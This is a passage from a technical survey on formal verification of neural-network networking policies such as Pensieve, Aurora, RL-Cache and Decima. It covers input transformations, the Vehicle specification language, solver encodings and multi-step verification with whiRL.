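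An operator is probably more interested in slow downloads, which means the opposite precondition, *a* + *b* ≥ 10. Both (1, 9) and (9, 1) satisfy it, but (3, 3), which is halfway between them in the transformed inputs, does not, so the region isn't convex. The condition allows several convex pieces, but no finite number of them can cover the region exactly. The curved edge has infinitely many points, so if there were finitely many pieces, at least one would contain two of those points and the point halfway between them. Both pairs on the edge add up to 10 seconds, but because the pairs are different, their geometric means add up to less than 10, which puts the halfway point outside the region.

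Approximation still works, but it takes more queries. Two lines that are straight in the logarithmic inputs can approximate the curve, one through its points (1, 9) and (5, 5) and the other through (5, 5) and (9, 1). Every pair that adds up to at least 10 seconds is on or above one of these lines, or has one download of at least 9 seconds. This gives four queries, each with a single linear constraint on *u* and *v*. Together they also cover some pairs that add up to as little as 8.94 seconds, so they prove a slightly stronger rule than the operator wanted.

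Some rules about two features stay linear after the logarithm. "The latest download took at least twice as long as the one before" becomes *u* ≥ *v* + 0.301. But "the buffer exceeds the last download time by at least 5 seconds" becomes a convex region with a curved edge, and replacing "at least" with "at most" makes the region non-convex. All three rules are linear in human units, so an operator couldn't easily guess which of them the tool can convert exactly.

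None of this undermines the paper's experiments, because the paper describes conversions only for *inrange* and *inset*. For slanted rules, a tool would have to build the approximation and make sure it errs in the safe direction. Two papers describe related methods. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) replaces certain curved specifications with looser convex ones, and one of its examples is conservation of energy in a learned model of a physical system. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) puts flat-sided bounds around the nonlinear equations of a system under neural control and passes them to a MILP solver together with the network. An engineer could also leave the rule in seconds and include the logarithm itself in the solver's query.

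### What the method proved about Pensieve

Pensieve has about 110,000 trainable parameters, and Dethise and colleagues checked most of its properties within 20 seconds each. Its inputs already have names and units, so the results show what an operator can learn from rules over features people can understand, but they do little to test the conversion.

One set of queries measured how far an attacker would have to shift the inputs to change a decision. The researchers used two situations. In the steady one, which they constructed, throughput is constant and the buffer is at its average for the test data, so an expert knows what the policy should do. In the uncertain one, taken from the test data, the policy gives several bitrates a high probability. The attacker can move each input under their control by up to ε times that input's full range. The search finds the smallest ε that changes the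 decision, to a precision of 0.001. The times cover the whole search, including repeated solver calls.

| Inputs the attacker controls | Smallest ε, steady | Time, steady | Smallest ε, uncertain | Time, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.081 | 21 s | 0.042 | 16 s |
| Previous bitrate | 0.331 | 47 s | 0.056 | 22 s |
| All throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 551 s | 0.062 | 32 s |
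| All throughputs | 0.288 | 135 s | 0.085 | 73 s |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 163 s | 0.104 | 85 s |
| Buffer, chunk sizes and chunks remaining | 0.329 | 93 s | 0.135 | 52 s |
| Buffer | 0.335 | 114 s | 0.140 | 73 s |

In the steady situation, an attacker who shifts every input by less than about 8% of its range can't change the decision, whatever combination of shifts they choose. In the uncertain situation, a shift of about 4% is enough to change it. According to the paper, the attacker must move the previous bitrate from 1,850 to 300 kilobits per second in the steady situation. That is 39% of the range from 300 to 4,300, not 33%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

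Each of these queries describes a box, so it would convert exactly if the inputs were logarithms. But the tool would have to set the limits in human units before taking logarithms. A shift of up to 1 megabit per second around a throughput of 3 gives a range of 2 to 4. In base-10 logarithms, that range extends from 0.176 below the original value to 0.125 above it, so applying the same ε directly to the transformed input would describe a different attack.

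Another set of queries let some inputs take arbitrary values, as if a measurement had failed. Wrong values for past throughput or the previous bitrate could change the decision in both situations, but wrong chunk sizes could not change it in either. Pensieve would make the same choice even if the inputs showed the next chunk as the same size at 750 kilobits per second as at 4,300. An operator might well want to know this, because a chunk's size helps determine how long it takes to download.

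In the steady situation, no value of the latest throughput changes the decision by itself, and neither does any combination of the last four download times. But shifting the latest throughput and the latest download time together by 34% of their ranges does change it. Tests that varied one kind of measurement at a time would have missed this. However, the solver may have found a pair of values that no real chunk could produce.

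The researchers began the proof about the 1,200-kilobit option with conditions that ought to favour it. Throughput was steady at 1,200 kilobits per second, the previous bitrate was also 1,200, and the buffer was neither especially high nor especially low. When they found no case where the option was the most probable, they dropped as many constraints as they could, leaving only the last four throughput measurements fixed. Their introduction says that no input at all makes this option the most probable. The query they report is narrower, because it fixes those four measurements at exactly 1,200 and so doesn't cover a connection at 1,500, or even 1,210. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so with the other inputs inside finite limits the result must extend to some throughputs near 1,200, but the paper doesn't say how near. A range from 1,100 to 1,300 would have been just as easy to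 write and more useful to an operator, though the solver might have needed longer.

Dethise and colleagues also mapped Pensieve's decisions. They varied the buffer and the throughput, fixed everything else, and used the solver to find every combination of active neurons that leads to a given choice. The network is linear within each combination, so the boundaries of each area on the map can be calculated exactly. With 6 seconds of buffered video and throughput below 1,250 kilobits per second, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate whether the previous chunk was at 300 or 750. Between the area where it always chose 300 and the area where it always chose 750, it kept the previous bitrate, which avoids needless switching. KAUST's *Interpretation, Verification and Privacy Techniques for Improving the Trustworthiness of Neural Networks* (2023), a summary of Dethise's doctoral thesis, describes a later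 extension that matches regions of the input space to exact linear functions of the inputs. If those inputs were logarithms, the functions would be linear in the logarithms, not in the quantities an operator knows.

### The RL-Cache test

RL-Cache is the paper's only test on transformed inputs. Dethise and colleagues say its implementation turns intelligible features into unintelligible variants to make learning easier, but they don't name the transformation. Kirilin and colleagues list the same eight features in their 2019 workshop paper and don't mention transforming them. The bins appear in the 2020 journal version, which is the version Dethise and colleagues cite. The transformation was therefore probably binning, but none of the three papers confirms that the verified network used it.

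If the transformation sorted each feature into bins, the convexity condition would hold automatically. There are finitely many bins, so any region, slanted or curved, becomes a finite set of points, and a single point is convex. It is slightly odd that binning meets the condition despite discarding information, while logarithms preserve all of it and don't meet the condition. Eight features with ten bins each have 100 million combinations, and including the historical version of each feature could raise this to 10¹⁶, far too many to query separately. A rule made of ranges doesn't need separate queries, because a MILP solver can use binary variables to choose among the allowed bins. A slanted rule about two features involves at most 100 pairs of bins, which is manageable.

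There is little evidence that the conversion works in practice. Dethise and colleagues describe the properties they tested on RL-Cache as "generic, trivial", and give the example of listing the combinations of active neurons that lead to a certain output. They report no run times for it, and no proof or counterexample for a rule about size or recency. They mention whether the cache prefers a small, recent object to a large, stale one only as a question an operator might want to ask.

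Network size may be part of the explanation. Kirilin and colleagues give hidden layer *l* a width of 5(6 − *l*)*n* neurons, where *n* is the number of inputs. With five hidden layers and the maximum of 160 inputs, the network has 12,000 hidden neurons and about 26 million weights, more than 200 times as many parameters as Pensieve. The network that was verified may have been smaller.

The activation function causes a separate problem. RL-Cache uses the *exponential linear unit* (ELU), which returns *x* when *x* is positive and α(eˣ − 1) otherwise, where α is a positive constant. For the solver, Dethise and colleagues replaced the ELU with a *shifted ReLU*, which in its usual form returns the larger of *x* and −1. When α is 1, the two functions agree for positive inputs and nearly agree for very negative ones. They differ most at *x* = −1, where the ELU returns −0.63 and the shifted ReLU returns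 −1. Later layers multiply these differences by their weights and add them up, so the error in the final output could be larger or smaller than the error in any one neuron.

The researchers observed that the difference was generally negligible in the trained network and did not change the output, but they give no measurements. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary testing, because a solver searches the whole region for any input that breaks the rule, and good agreement on typical inputs is little evidence that the error is small at that input. The substitution can therefore hide a real violation or produce one that the real network doesn't have.

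They suggest approximating the ELU with more straight pieces if higher accuracy is needed, but this would slow the solver down and still not restore the guarantee. To restore it, an engineer could bound the ELU from above and below and let each neuron take any value between the bounds. For inputs between −1 and 0 with α = 1, the straight line joining the ends of the curve lies above it, and the line touching it at −0.5 lies below. The lines are never more than about 0.09 apart. With similar bounds for the rest of the curve, the solver's search would cover everything the real network can do, so any proof would apply to RL-Cache itself, although some counterexamples might be spurious. Alternatively, the engineer could retrain the policy with ReLUs, as Eliyahu and colleagues did with Aurora, and deploy the retrained network.

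## Verifying the transformation together with the network

To rewrite a property, someone has to describe *e*(*P*), the set of network inputs that a precondition produces, and this was already awkward for a rule about the total of two download times. An engineer can instead leave the rule in human units and give the solver both the transformation and the network. The query's free variables are then in seconds or bytes, and the solver verifies *f*(*e*(*x*)), the function that the running system computes. Nobody has to describe *e*(*P*), because the solver considers only network inputs that *e* produces.

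The difficulty then lies in *e*. Scaling doesn't make a solver's query any harder, but an engineer has to approximate a logarithm, and a learned encoder can make the network many times larger.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues reach this view by asking how a proof about a network can support a proof about the program around it. Their example is the car controller mentioned earlier. The car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step, the controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and changes the car's sideways velocity. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and the wind speed can shift by up to 1 unit between steps.

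They separate three properties:

- The *system property*, Ψ, is that the car never leaves the road.
- The *solution property*, Φ, is a rule about the controller in metres. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.
- The *network property*, Ξ, is the same rule in terms of the scaled numbers that the network receives.

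Three lemmas connect these properties. In the lemmas, *s* is the program around the controller, *u* converts the network's output into human units (for the car, *u* leaves the output unchanged), and *u*∘*g*∘*e* means applying *e*, then *g*, then *u*.

- For every function *h*, Φ(*h*) implies Ψ(*s*(*h*)). Any controller that obeys the rule in metres keeps the car on the road.
- For every network *g*, Ξ(*g*) implies Φ(*u*∘*g*∘*e*). Any network that obeys the scaled rule obeys the rule in metres once the transformation is attached.
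- Ξ(*f*) holds. The trained network obeys the scaled rule.

The lemma about the road can be proved without any knowledge of neural networks. If the output were exactly the previous reading minus twice the current one, it would cancel the car's position and drift, apart from the sensor errors and the next shift in the wind. The car's next distance from the centre is therefore at most 3 metres, which is half the width of the road. This is the sum of 0.5 metres for twice the current sensor error, 0.25 for the previous error, 1 for the wind and 1.25 for the controller's departure from the ideal output. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the rule applies again at the following step. Daggitt and colleagues prove the lemma by induction in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checks proofs that people write in a formal language.

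A solver such as Marabou should prove the lemma about the trained network. Specialised verifiers handle networks of up to millions of neurons, whereas the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside an interactive prover had a few hundred.

Neither network verifiers nor interactive provers are good at proving the middle lemma, which links Ξ to Φ. Network verifiers aren't designed for discrete quantities or for the arbitrary computation that a transformation may contain. An interactive prover can express both, but the user would have to write out Ξ by hand in unitless numbers, and Ξ grows with the number of inputs. This missing link is called the embedding gap. In practice, engineers write the same rule separately for training, the verifier and the prover, and rely on their own judgement that the versions agree.

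Most proofs about networking policies don't establish a system property. The result about Pensieve's 1,200-kilobit option concerns a network property, which is also a solution property because Pensieve's inputs are already in human units. Proving a system property, such as that viewers rarely see the video stall, would also require a model of the connection and the player.

### What Vehicle does with the transformation

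Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle, a specification language and compiler, to close the gap. For the car, the user writes the rule in metres and includes the normalisation, (*x* + 4)/8, as a function in the same file. The compiler converts the 3.25-metre limits into the scaled limits given earlier. It then writes two Marabou queries, one to find an output that is too high and one to find an output that is too low. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so the user would see inputs of 0.75 and 0.5 as 2 metres and 0 metres.

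Vehicle also generates a training loss function and Agda code from the same file. The loss function penalises violations but doesn't guarantee that the trained network has none. The Agda code lets the proof about the road use the verifier's result. Agda checks a stored fingerprint of the network file instead of repeating the verification, so the proof fails if someone has retrained the network since. This check wouldn't detect that the running controller scales its readings with different constants.

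However, Vehicle doesn't pass the transformation to the solver, because VNN-LIB, the standard query format for network verifiers, has variables only for a network's inputs and outputs (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024, *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*). The compiler therefore has to solve for each quantity in human terms as a function of the inputs and substitute the result into the rule. Suppose a policy receives the sum and the difference of two download times, *x*₀ = *a* + *b* and *x*₁ = *a* − *b*. Solving gives *a* = (*x*₀ + *x*₁)/2 and *b* = (*x*₀ − *x*₁)/2, so "both downloads took at least 2 seconds" becomes *x*₀ + *x*₁ ≥ 4 and *x*₀ − *x*₁ ≥ 4. Vehicle thus rewrites properties automatically, which is safer than rewriting them by hand. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the compilation to verifier queries is sound, though they haven't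 formalised Vehicle's export to Agda.

Because the compiler works backwards from inputs to human quantities, it supports only transformations that it can invert. Which ones it can invert depends on its algebra solver. A solver for linear equations handles scaling, while a stronger one could also recover *a* = 10ᵘ from a logarithmic input *u*. But the rule would then contain 10ᵘ, and few network verifiers accept nonlinear constraints. If the rule isn't linear, the version of Vehicle that targets Marabou reports an error that identifies the source of the nonlinearity.

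It is less clear how Vehicle handles linear transformations that lose information. If a policy receives only the change in latency, *x* = *a* − *b*, no equation recovers both *a* and *b*. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's published algorithm stops with an error when it can't find an equation for a variable. The earlier description of Vehicle also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by combining its lower and upper limits. Suppose the rule applies when current latency *a* is at least 150 milliseconds and previous latency *b* was at most 100. Substituting *a* = *x* + *b* gives *b* ≥ 150 − *x*. Combining this with *b* ≤ 100 gives *x* ≥ 50, which is exactly the set of changes that latencies covered by the rule can produce.

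An operator also can't check rules that mix "for every" and "there exists", such as a rule that for every throughput there is some buffer level at which the policy picks the top bitrate.

Even with these limits, Vehicle seems to do more than its competitors. According to Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, two other specification languages, DNNV and CAISAR, can't in general include normalisation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) compares eight existing tools and marks only Vehicle as addressing the embedding gap. Developers of both Vehicle and CAISAR co-wrote the comparison.

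Compilation is fast. A standard set of ten properties for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, written in units such as radians and metres per second, compiled into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For two other common kinds of property, compile time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to 6,000 inputs. Pensieve and RL-Cache have far fewer, so solving the queries would take almost all of the time.

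### Transformations that a solver can take exactly

An engineer can attach scaling to a network without any new software, because the first layer of a network already multiplies and adds. Let the transformation be *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, and let the first layer compute *Wz* + *b*. Substituting for *z* gives

*W*(*x* − μ)/σ + *b* = (*W*/σ)*x* + (*b* − *W*μ/σ).

A layer with weights *W*/σ and bias *b* − *W*μ/σ therefore produces the same outputs directly from *x*. With several inputs, each weight is divided by the standard deviation of its own input.

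For example, a neuron might receive scaled values of throughput, which has a mean of 3 megabits per second and a standard deviation of 2, and buffered video, which has a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. Its weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and its bias is 0.1. Folding the scaling into the neuron gives new weights of 0.8/2 = 0.4 and −0.5/5 = −0.1, and a new bias of 0.1 − 0.8 × 3/2 + 0.5 × 10/5 = −0.1. At 7 megabits per second with 15 seconds of video, the scaled inputs are 2 and 1, so the original neuron computes 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. The new neuron computes 2.8 − 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.2 from the unscaled inputs.

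The new network has no extra neurons, and a precondition such as "throughput is at most 1 megabit per second" can be written in the query without conversion. If the engineer also deploys this network in place of the old one and its normaliser, there are no separate constants to lose or update by accident. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey object to a related practice, merging several networks into one file for the verifier, because users then verify something other than what they deploy, but this objection doesn't apply if users deploy the merged file.

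Any other linear transformation folds into the first layer in the same way, even if it has no inverse. If an input with weight 0.6 is the difference between two latencies, the new layer gives the latencies weights of 0.6 and −0.6. The solver starts with the latencies, so it doesn't have to recover them from their difference.

Piecewise-linear functions need a few extra neurons. Clipping *z* to the range from −10 to 10 takes two neurons, because it equals ReLU(*z* + 10) − ReLU(*z* − 10) − 10. The smaller of *a* and *b* is *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*), so a minimum over ten measurements takes nine. Aurora's minimum latency covers the whole connection, which may be much longer than the ten intervals the policy sees. An engineer can therefore represent it by a free variable that is no larger than any of the ten latencies.

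ReLUs can't reproduce the jumps between bins, but a MILP solver can. Each bin gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The object's size must lie within the chosen bin's limits, and the network receives that bin's value. The operator's rule about objects smaller than 10,000 bytes can then go into an RL-Cache query unchanged, because size in bytes is now one of the variables. If the threshold falls inside a bin, the solver automatically includes the whole bin, since some objects in it satisfy the rule. RL-Cache would need at most 160 binary variables, few compared with its thousands of neurons.

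Yes-or-no variables still add to the solver's search. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that engineers most commonly let a yes-or-no input take any value from 0 to 1, because either-or constraints drastically increase the computation needed for verification. The solver may then return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which is meaningless for a yes-or-no input.

In the standard benchmarks, whoever prepares the network has to do this work. The annual competition for network verifiers uses VNN-LIB, so a transformation can be included only if someone has built it into the network file. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes five networks that choose video bitrates, and the benchmark's designers tailored both the networks and their specifications to the competition.

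### Bounding curved transformations

A logarithm has no straight pieces, so the engineer has to enclose it between straight lines. In the imagined version of Pensieve that receives the base-10 logarithm of each download time, suppose download times lie between 1 and 10 seconds. The line joining the ends of the curve lies below it, and a parallel line that touches the curve at 3.9 seconds lies above it. The engineer tells the solver that the download time and the network's input can be any pair between the two lines.

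A proof under this assumption covers the real logarithm, so the method is sound. However, the solver also considers inputs that the real transformation would never produce. The two lines are 0.269 apart, so for a download of 3.9 seconds, the solver considers the logarithm of anything from 2.1 to 3.9 seconds as a possible input. A policy that behaves well on accurate inputs could easily fail under that much distortion.

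Splitting the range makes the lines fit better:

| Pieces between 1 and 10 seconds | Gap between the lines | Largest distortion of the download time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4% |

Doubling the number of pieces cuts the gap to about a quarter, but every piece needs a switch. Pensieve receives eight download times, and using four pieces for each gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, on top of those from the network's neurons.

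In exchange, the operator's rule stays simple. "The last two downloads took at least 10 seconds in total" fails the convexity condition in the logarithmic inputs, and checking it took four approximate queries. With the logarithm inside the query, the rule is the single linear constraint *a* + *b* ≥ 10. If the solver finds a violation, it returns the download times in seconds, so the engineer can compute the true logarithms and run the policy on them. If the policy behaves correctly, the counterexample was spurious, and the engineer can approximate the logarithm with more pieces around those values. A rule that only sets a range for each feature doesn't need the logarithm in the query, because it converts exactly to the logarithmic inputs.

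Ratios need a different enclosure. Aurora's latency ratio *r* is the latency *L* divided by the minimum latency *M*, so *L* = *rM*, a product of two variables. Suppose *r* is between 1 and 2 and *M* is between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Neither *r* − 1 nor *M* − 20 can be negative, so their product can't be either. Expanding that product gives *L* ≥ *M* + 20*r* − 20. The other three combinations of limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds, all linear. At *r* = 1.5 and *M* = 110, the true latency is 165 milliseconds and the bounds allow anything from 120 to 210. If the engineer splits the range of *M* so that one piece runs from 100 to 120, the bounds for that piece allow only 160 to 170. Bounds of the same form would work for RL-Cache's product of frequency and size.

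Including the ratio's calculation in the query doesn't restore the information the ratio discards, so the rule "never speed up when latency is above 150 milliseconds" is still unreasonable for Aurora. But the minimum latency is now a variable in the query, so an operator who knows that it is at most 50 milliseconds on every path can add that as a constraint. Latency above 150 milliseconds then implies a ratio above 3, and Aurora might well obey the rule under that constraint.

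### Learned encoders as extra layers

The inputs to an encoder often have names, even though the coordinates of the embedding it learns do not. Decima, for example, describes each stage of a job by five features, including the number of tasks in the stage and their total duration. Because the encoder is also a neural network, a verifier can treat it as extra layers and take the named features as inputs. The rules are then written in terms of those features, so it doesn't matter that the embedding's coordinates are arbitrary.

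Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, did this for a copy of Decima that they trained with the original code. Decima computes a stage's embedding from those of the stages that depend on it. It passes each of those embeddings through a small network, adds the results, passes the sum through another small network, and adds the stage's own features. Their tool, vegas, writes out these repeated steps as one large network for a particular set of jobs. This network has 140 layers, counting each activation function as a layer, and a median of 5,845 activations for workloads of five jobs and 10,997 for ten, many times more than Pensieve has. Wu and colleagues knew of no verifier that could handle this structure without substantial extra programming.

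The main property they checked was *strategy-proofness*, meaning that users can't get a job scheduled sooner by exaggerating its workload. The precondition lets the owner of a job that is not next in line multiply the number of tasks and the total duration of its waiting stages, each by any factor from 1 to 20, as long as the average task duration doesn't fall. For example, the owner could report a stage with 10 tasks and a total duration of 50 seconds as having 100 tasks and 800 seconds. The postcondition is that none of the job's stages gets the highest score. All the limits are linear in the two features. They are also multiples of the true values, so dividing each feature by a fixed constant before it entered the encoder would leave the rule unchanged.

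Bounds loosen as they pass through 140 layers, so vegas works in both directions. It first works forwards from the precondition to compute a range for every neuron. Then it assumes the property is violated and works backwards, using linear programming to find the range each neuron would have to be in. In the paper's toy example, the precondition keeps one neuron between −0.1 and 1, but a violation would require it to be −1.5 or less, so no violation is possible. If repeated passes are inconclusive, vegas sends the tightened ranges to a MILP solver.

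With a limit of one hour per query, 32 threads and 128 gigabytes of memory, the results were:

| Method before the MILP solver | Solved, 5 jobs (of 66) | Solved, 10 jobs (of 232) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bounds only | 26 | 207 |
| One backward pass | 46 | 224 |
| Repeated passes | 49 | 226 |

The best method solved 275 of the 298 queries. Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries, but these add up to 305, so the exact split is uncertain. Either way, Decima resisted exaggeration in most queries but not all. The failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary workloads, because the researchers chose moments when two jobs had close scores and a small change might reverse their order.

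A separate test shows how much precision linear bounds lose on a network this deep. With the MILP solver switched off and exaggeration limited to a factor of 8, forward bounds alone proved none of the 298 queries, while repeated passes in both directions proved 119. Adding a bounded logarithm in front of such a network would probably cause a similar loss of precision, because the extra slack from the logarithm's bounds would pass through every later layer.

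Wu and colleagues also checked sequences of five scheduling decisions. A faster version of the method treated each decision separately, ignoring the constraints that earlier decisions impose. In 30 of 55 cases it explored sequences that could not happen, and in one of them it explored 203 sequences when only two were possible. On those 30 cases, the faster version proved strategy-proofness 19 times and could not produce genuine counterexamples. The exact version proved it 22 times and found violations in the other eight. The exact version took about three times as long on average, even though it reused the parts of the network that did not change between decisions.

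Each of these proofs covers exaggerated versions of one recorded workload, with a fixed number of jobs and fixed dependencies between stages. A different arrangement of stages produces a different network and needs a new query. The guarantee is narrow, but it concerns tasks and durations, and obtaining it doesn't require interpreting an embedding.

### Generative models in front of the network

Sometimes even the raw inputs are unsuitable for writing rules. A controller that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel brightnesses, and none of them corresponds to a condition such as "the car is 2 metres left of the centre". No formula gives the pixels for a given position, so several groups have trained a network to generate them.

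*Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a decoder that turns each point in a space of meaningful configurations into an image. The verifier receives the decoder and the perception network as one function, so the precondition is a region of configurations. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) similarly puts an image generator in front of a controller. This reduces the problem to verifying a controller whose inputs are physical states, for which methods already exist. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes as the state of the art a version of this design in which the generator produces images from the system's state alone.

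These designs give weaker guarantees than the Decima case, though they look similar. Decima's encoder is part of the running system, so verifying it adds no new assumption. The image generator is used only in the proof, where it replaces a real camera. If it never produces skid marks or low sun, the solver never checks the controller on them and may report a proof even if the controller fails on real images that contain them. The 2021 paper acknowledges that its guarantees are only as strong as the generator. It measures the generator's *recall*, which is how much of the space of plausible images the generator covers, but high recall on test images doesn't make the proof sound for the real camera.

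*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the idea where nobody has specified the meaningful quantities in advance. It trains a variational autoencoder to compress images into short vectors and reconstruct the images from them. It then labels the vectors with control actions and encloses each group in a flat-sided region that a verifier can use as a precondition. The paper tests safety and performance rules on two driving controllers. The regions have readable names, but these describe the controller's actions, which are coarser terms than distances in metres.

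All four papers concern controllers or perception systems that use images. A congestion controller that read raw packet timestamps would pose a similar problem, and a generator could produce timestamps from a link's capacity, delay and loss rate. Network engineers already have simulators that do this, but they are ordinary programs with queues and random events, so a solver couldn't treat them as extra layers of the controller's neural network. Someone would have to train a neural network to imitate the simulator and then show that its output covered the traffic on real links.

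## Choosing inputs that operators can read

Rewriting a rule and verifying the transformation both take the policy's inputs as given. A designer could instead choose inputs that operators already understand, so that a rule can go into the query almost as written. Eliyahu and colleagues note that designers of networking policies often do this already. Aurora and Pensieve each receive a short list of statistics that experts picked, whereas an image classifier receives raw pixels and has to learn what to look for.

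This helps a verifier partly because the networks can be small. In Eliyahu and colleagues' list of 13 learned systems, nine have fewer than 400 neurons, presumably because the experts have already extracted most of the useful information. Decima's listed count of 48 neurons understates its size, though, because it reuses them so often that Wu and colleagues' written-out version had thousands. Named inputs also let an engineer write rules about whole classes of situations, whereas a lot of earlier verification work checked only whether a tiny change to one particular input could alter the output. It's also easier to say which inputs can follow which. For example, Aurora's next input is its current history with the oldest interval removed and a new one added.

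Eliyahu and colleagues therefore want designers to think about verification when they choose a policy's inputs. Kazak and colleagues had given similar advice two years earlier, after finding that two kinds of input caused trouble. The first kind is input that should not affect the decision. DeepRM, a policy that assigns jobs to a cluster's processors and memory, receives its information as a kind of picture, in which infinitely many input values can mean "half the processors are busy". Switching between those values could change its decision. The second kind is inputs that depend on each other, such as Pensieve's past throughputs and download times. To avoid impossible combinations, Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries per rule, fixing different download times in each query. This took about 100 minutes per rule and still left out most possible download times.

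A designer could remove the second problem by giving Pensieve each past chunk's size and download time but not its throughput. The information would be the same, and the solver would no longer need a constraint on a product. However, the network would have to learn to divide size by time, which might make it less accurate.

### Following a policy over several decisions

A congestion controller that keeps slowing down on a clear path is broken, though slowing down once does little harm. To detect this fault, a query has to cover a sequence of decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, does this by *unrolling* the policy. It makes *k* copies of the neural network, gives each copy its own inputs, and joins them into one large network that a solver can check in a single query.

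The engineer supplies limits for every input, a condition *I* that describes the possible starting states, and a relation *T*(*x*, *x*′) that holds when the input *x*′ can follow the input *x*. The engineer also defines which states are bad or good. A *safety* property says that a bad state never occurs. To look for a violation, whiRL asks the solver for inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ such that

*I*(*x*₁) holds, *T*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ₊₁) holds for every neighbouring pair, and at least one *x*ᵢ is bad.

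A *liveness* property requires that a good state eventually occurs. A violation must therefore go on forever, so whiRL searches for a loop, which is a sequence of *k* linked states, none of them good, whose last state is identical to an earlier one. If the system can return to a state once, it can repeat the loop forever.

For Aurora, any state can be a starting state, since a congestion controller should recover from any situation. *T* requires consecutive histories to overlap. If the history were only three intervals long, with latency ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the next history would have to be 1.2, 1.5 and some new value. Ten decisions in a row, each based on ten intervals, therefore involve only 19 different intervals. With three numbers per interval, the solver has 57 free numbers instead of 300.

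The number of neurons still grows with every copy, and eight copies of Aurora have as many neurons as one copy of Pensieve. A search with *k* copies also can't rule out a violation that takes more than *k* steps to appear. If *T* is too permissive, a counterexample may include a step that couldn't happen on a real network.

### What the rules showed about Aurora and Pensieve

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four rules on the ReLU version of Aurora. In all four, every latency ratio in the history lies between 1.00 and 1.01, and every latency gradient lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The rules differ in the sending ratio and in the output they forbid.

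| Rule | Sending ratios | Forbidden output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In excellent conditions, don't keep the same rate forever | All 1 | 0 | No violation up to *k* = 10 |
| 2. In excellent conditions, eventually speed up | All 1 | 0 or negative | Violated at *k* = 2 |
| 3. Under heavy loss, slow down | All at least 2 | 0 or positive | Violated at *k* = 1 |
| 4. Under constant heavy loss, eventually slow down | All at least 2 | 0 or positive | No violation up to *k* = 8, then timed out |

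Rules 3 and 4 describe a link with a very small buffer. When a sender exceeds the link's capacity, packets have little room to queue, so the link drops them and the delay stays low. In the counterexample to rule 3, at least half the packets are lost and the loss rate fluctuates, but Aurora does not change its rate. The search for rule 4 found no loop in which Aurora does this forever. It took seconds for *k* up to 3, minutes up to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. For 9 and 10, the solver returned no answer within 24 hours.

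This version of Aurora probably passes rule 1 only because it slows down on every perfectly steady path within the ranges. By the paper's formula, a loop at *k* = 2 is a single state that follows itself, so all ten intervals in its history must be the same. Passing rule 1 means that Aurora's output is never exactly 0 on such a history, and violating rule 2 means that the output is negative on at least one. Because the output changes continuously with the inputs, it can't go from negative to positive without passing through 0, so it must be negative on all of these histories. This conclusion assumes that whiRL ran the search exactly as the formula specifies.

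The two rules for Pensieve cover streaming a short video from the beginning. Pensieve's inputs include the number of chunks left, which falls at every step, so no state can repeat and a search for loops would find nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues instead searched for sequences of *k* decisions with no good state among them.

Under the first rule, if the buffer always holds at least 4 seconds of video and every chunk downloads in less than 4 seconds, Pensieve should not choose the lowest bitrate for the whole video. whiRL found a violation for every *k* from 2 to 8, which corresponds to videos of 12 to 36 seconds. Under the second rule, if the buffer holds just one chunk and every download takes more than 4 seconds, Pensieve should not keep choosing anything above the lowest bitrate. whiRL found no violation for the same values of *k*. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the results differ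 because the reward heavily penalizes stalled playback, which trains the policy to be cautious.

A policy can behave sensibly and still break the first rule as written, even though every operator understands the quantities in it. Suppose a connection slows to 310 kilobits per second after the first chunk. A 4-second chunk at the lowest bitrate, 300, downloads in 3.9 seconds, so the rule still applies. But the same chunk at 750 would take almost 10 seconds and probably stall the video, so the lowest bitrate is the right choice. Eliyahu and colleagues say that in their counterexamples, the inputs did show that a higher bitrate was possible.

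They also warn that the failures may not show how a deployed system would behave. They had modified the policies to suit the solver, and a deployed system may include hand-written checks that override the network.

### Longer runs and fewer inputs

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended whiRL to prove rules for runs of any length. The new version, whiRL 2.0, uses *k-induction*. To prove a liveness property, it searches for a sequence of *k* linked states, starting from any state, that contains no good state. If the solver finds no such sequence, every *k* consecutive states include a good one, however long the run.

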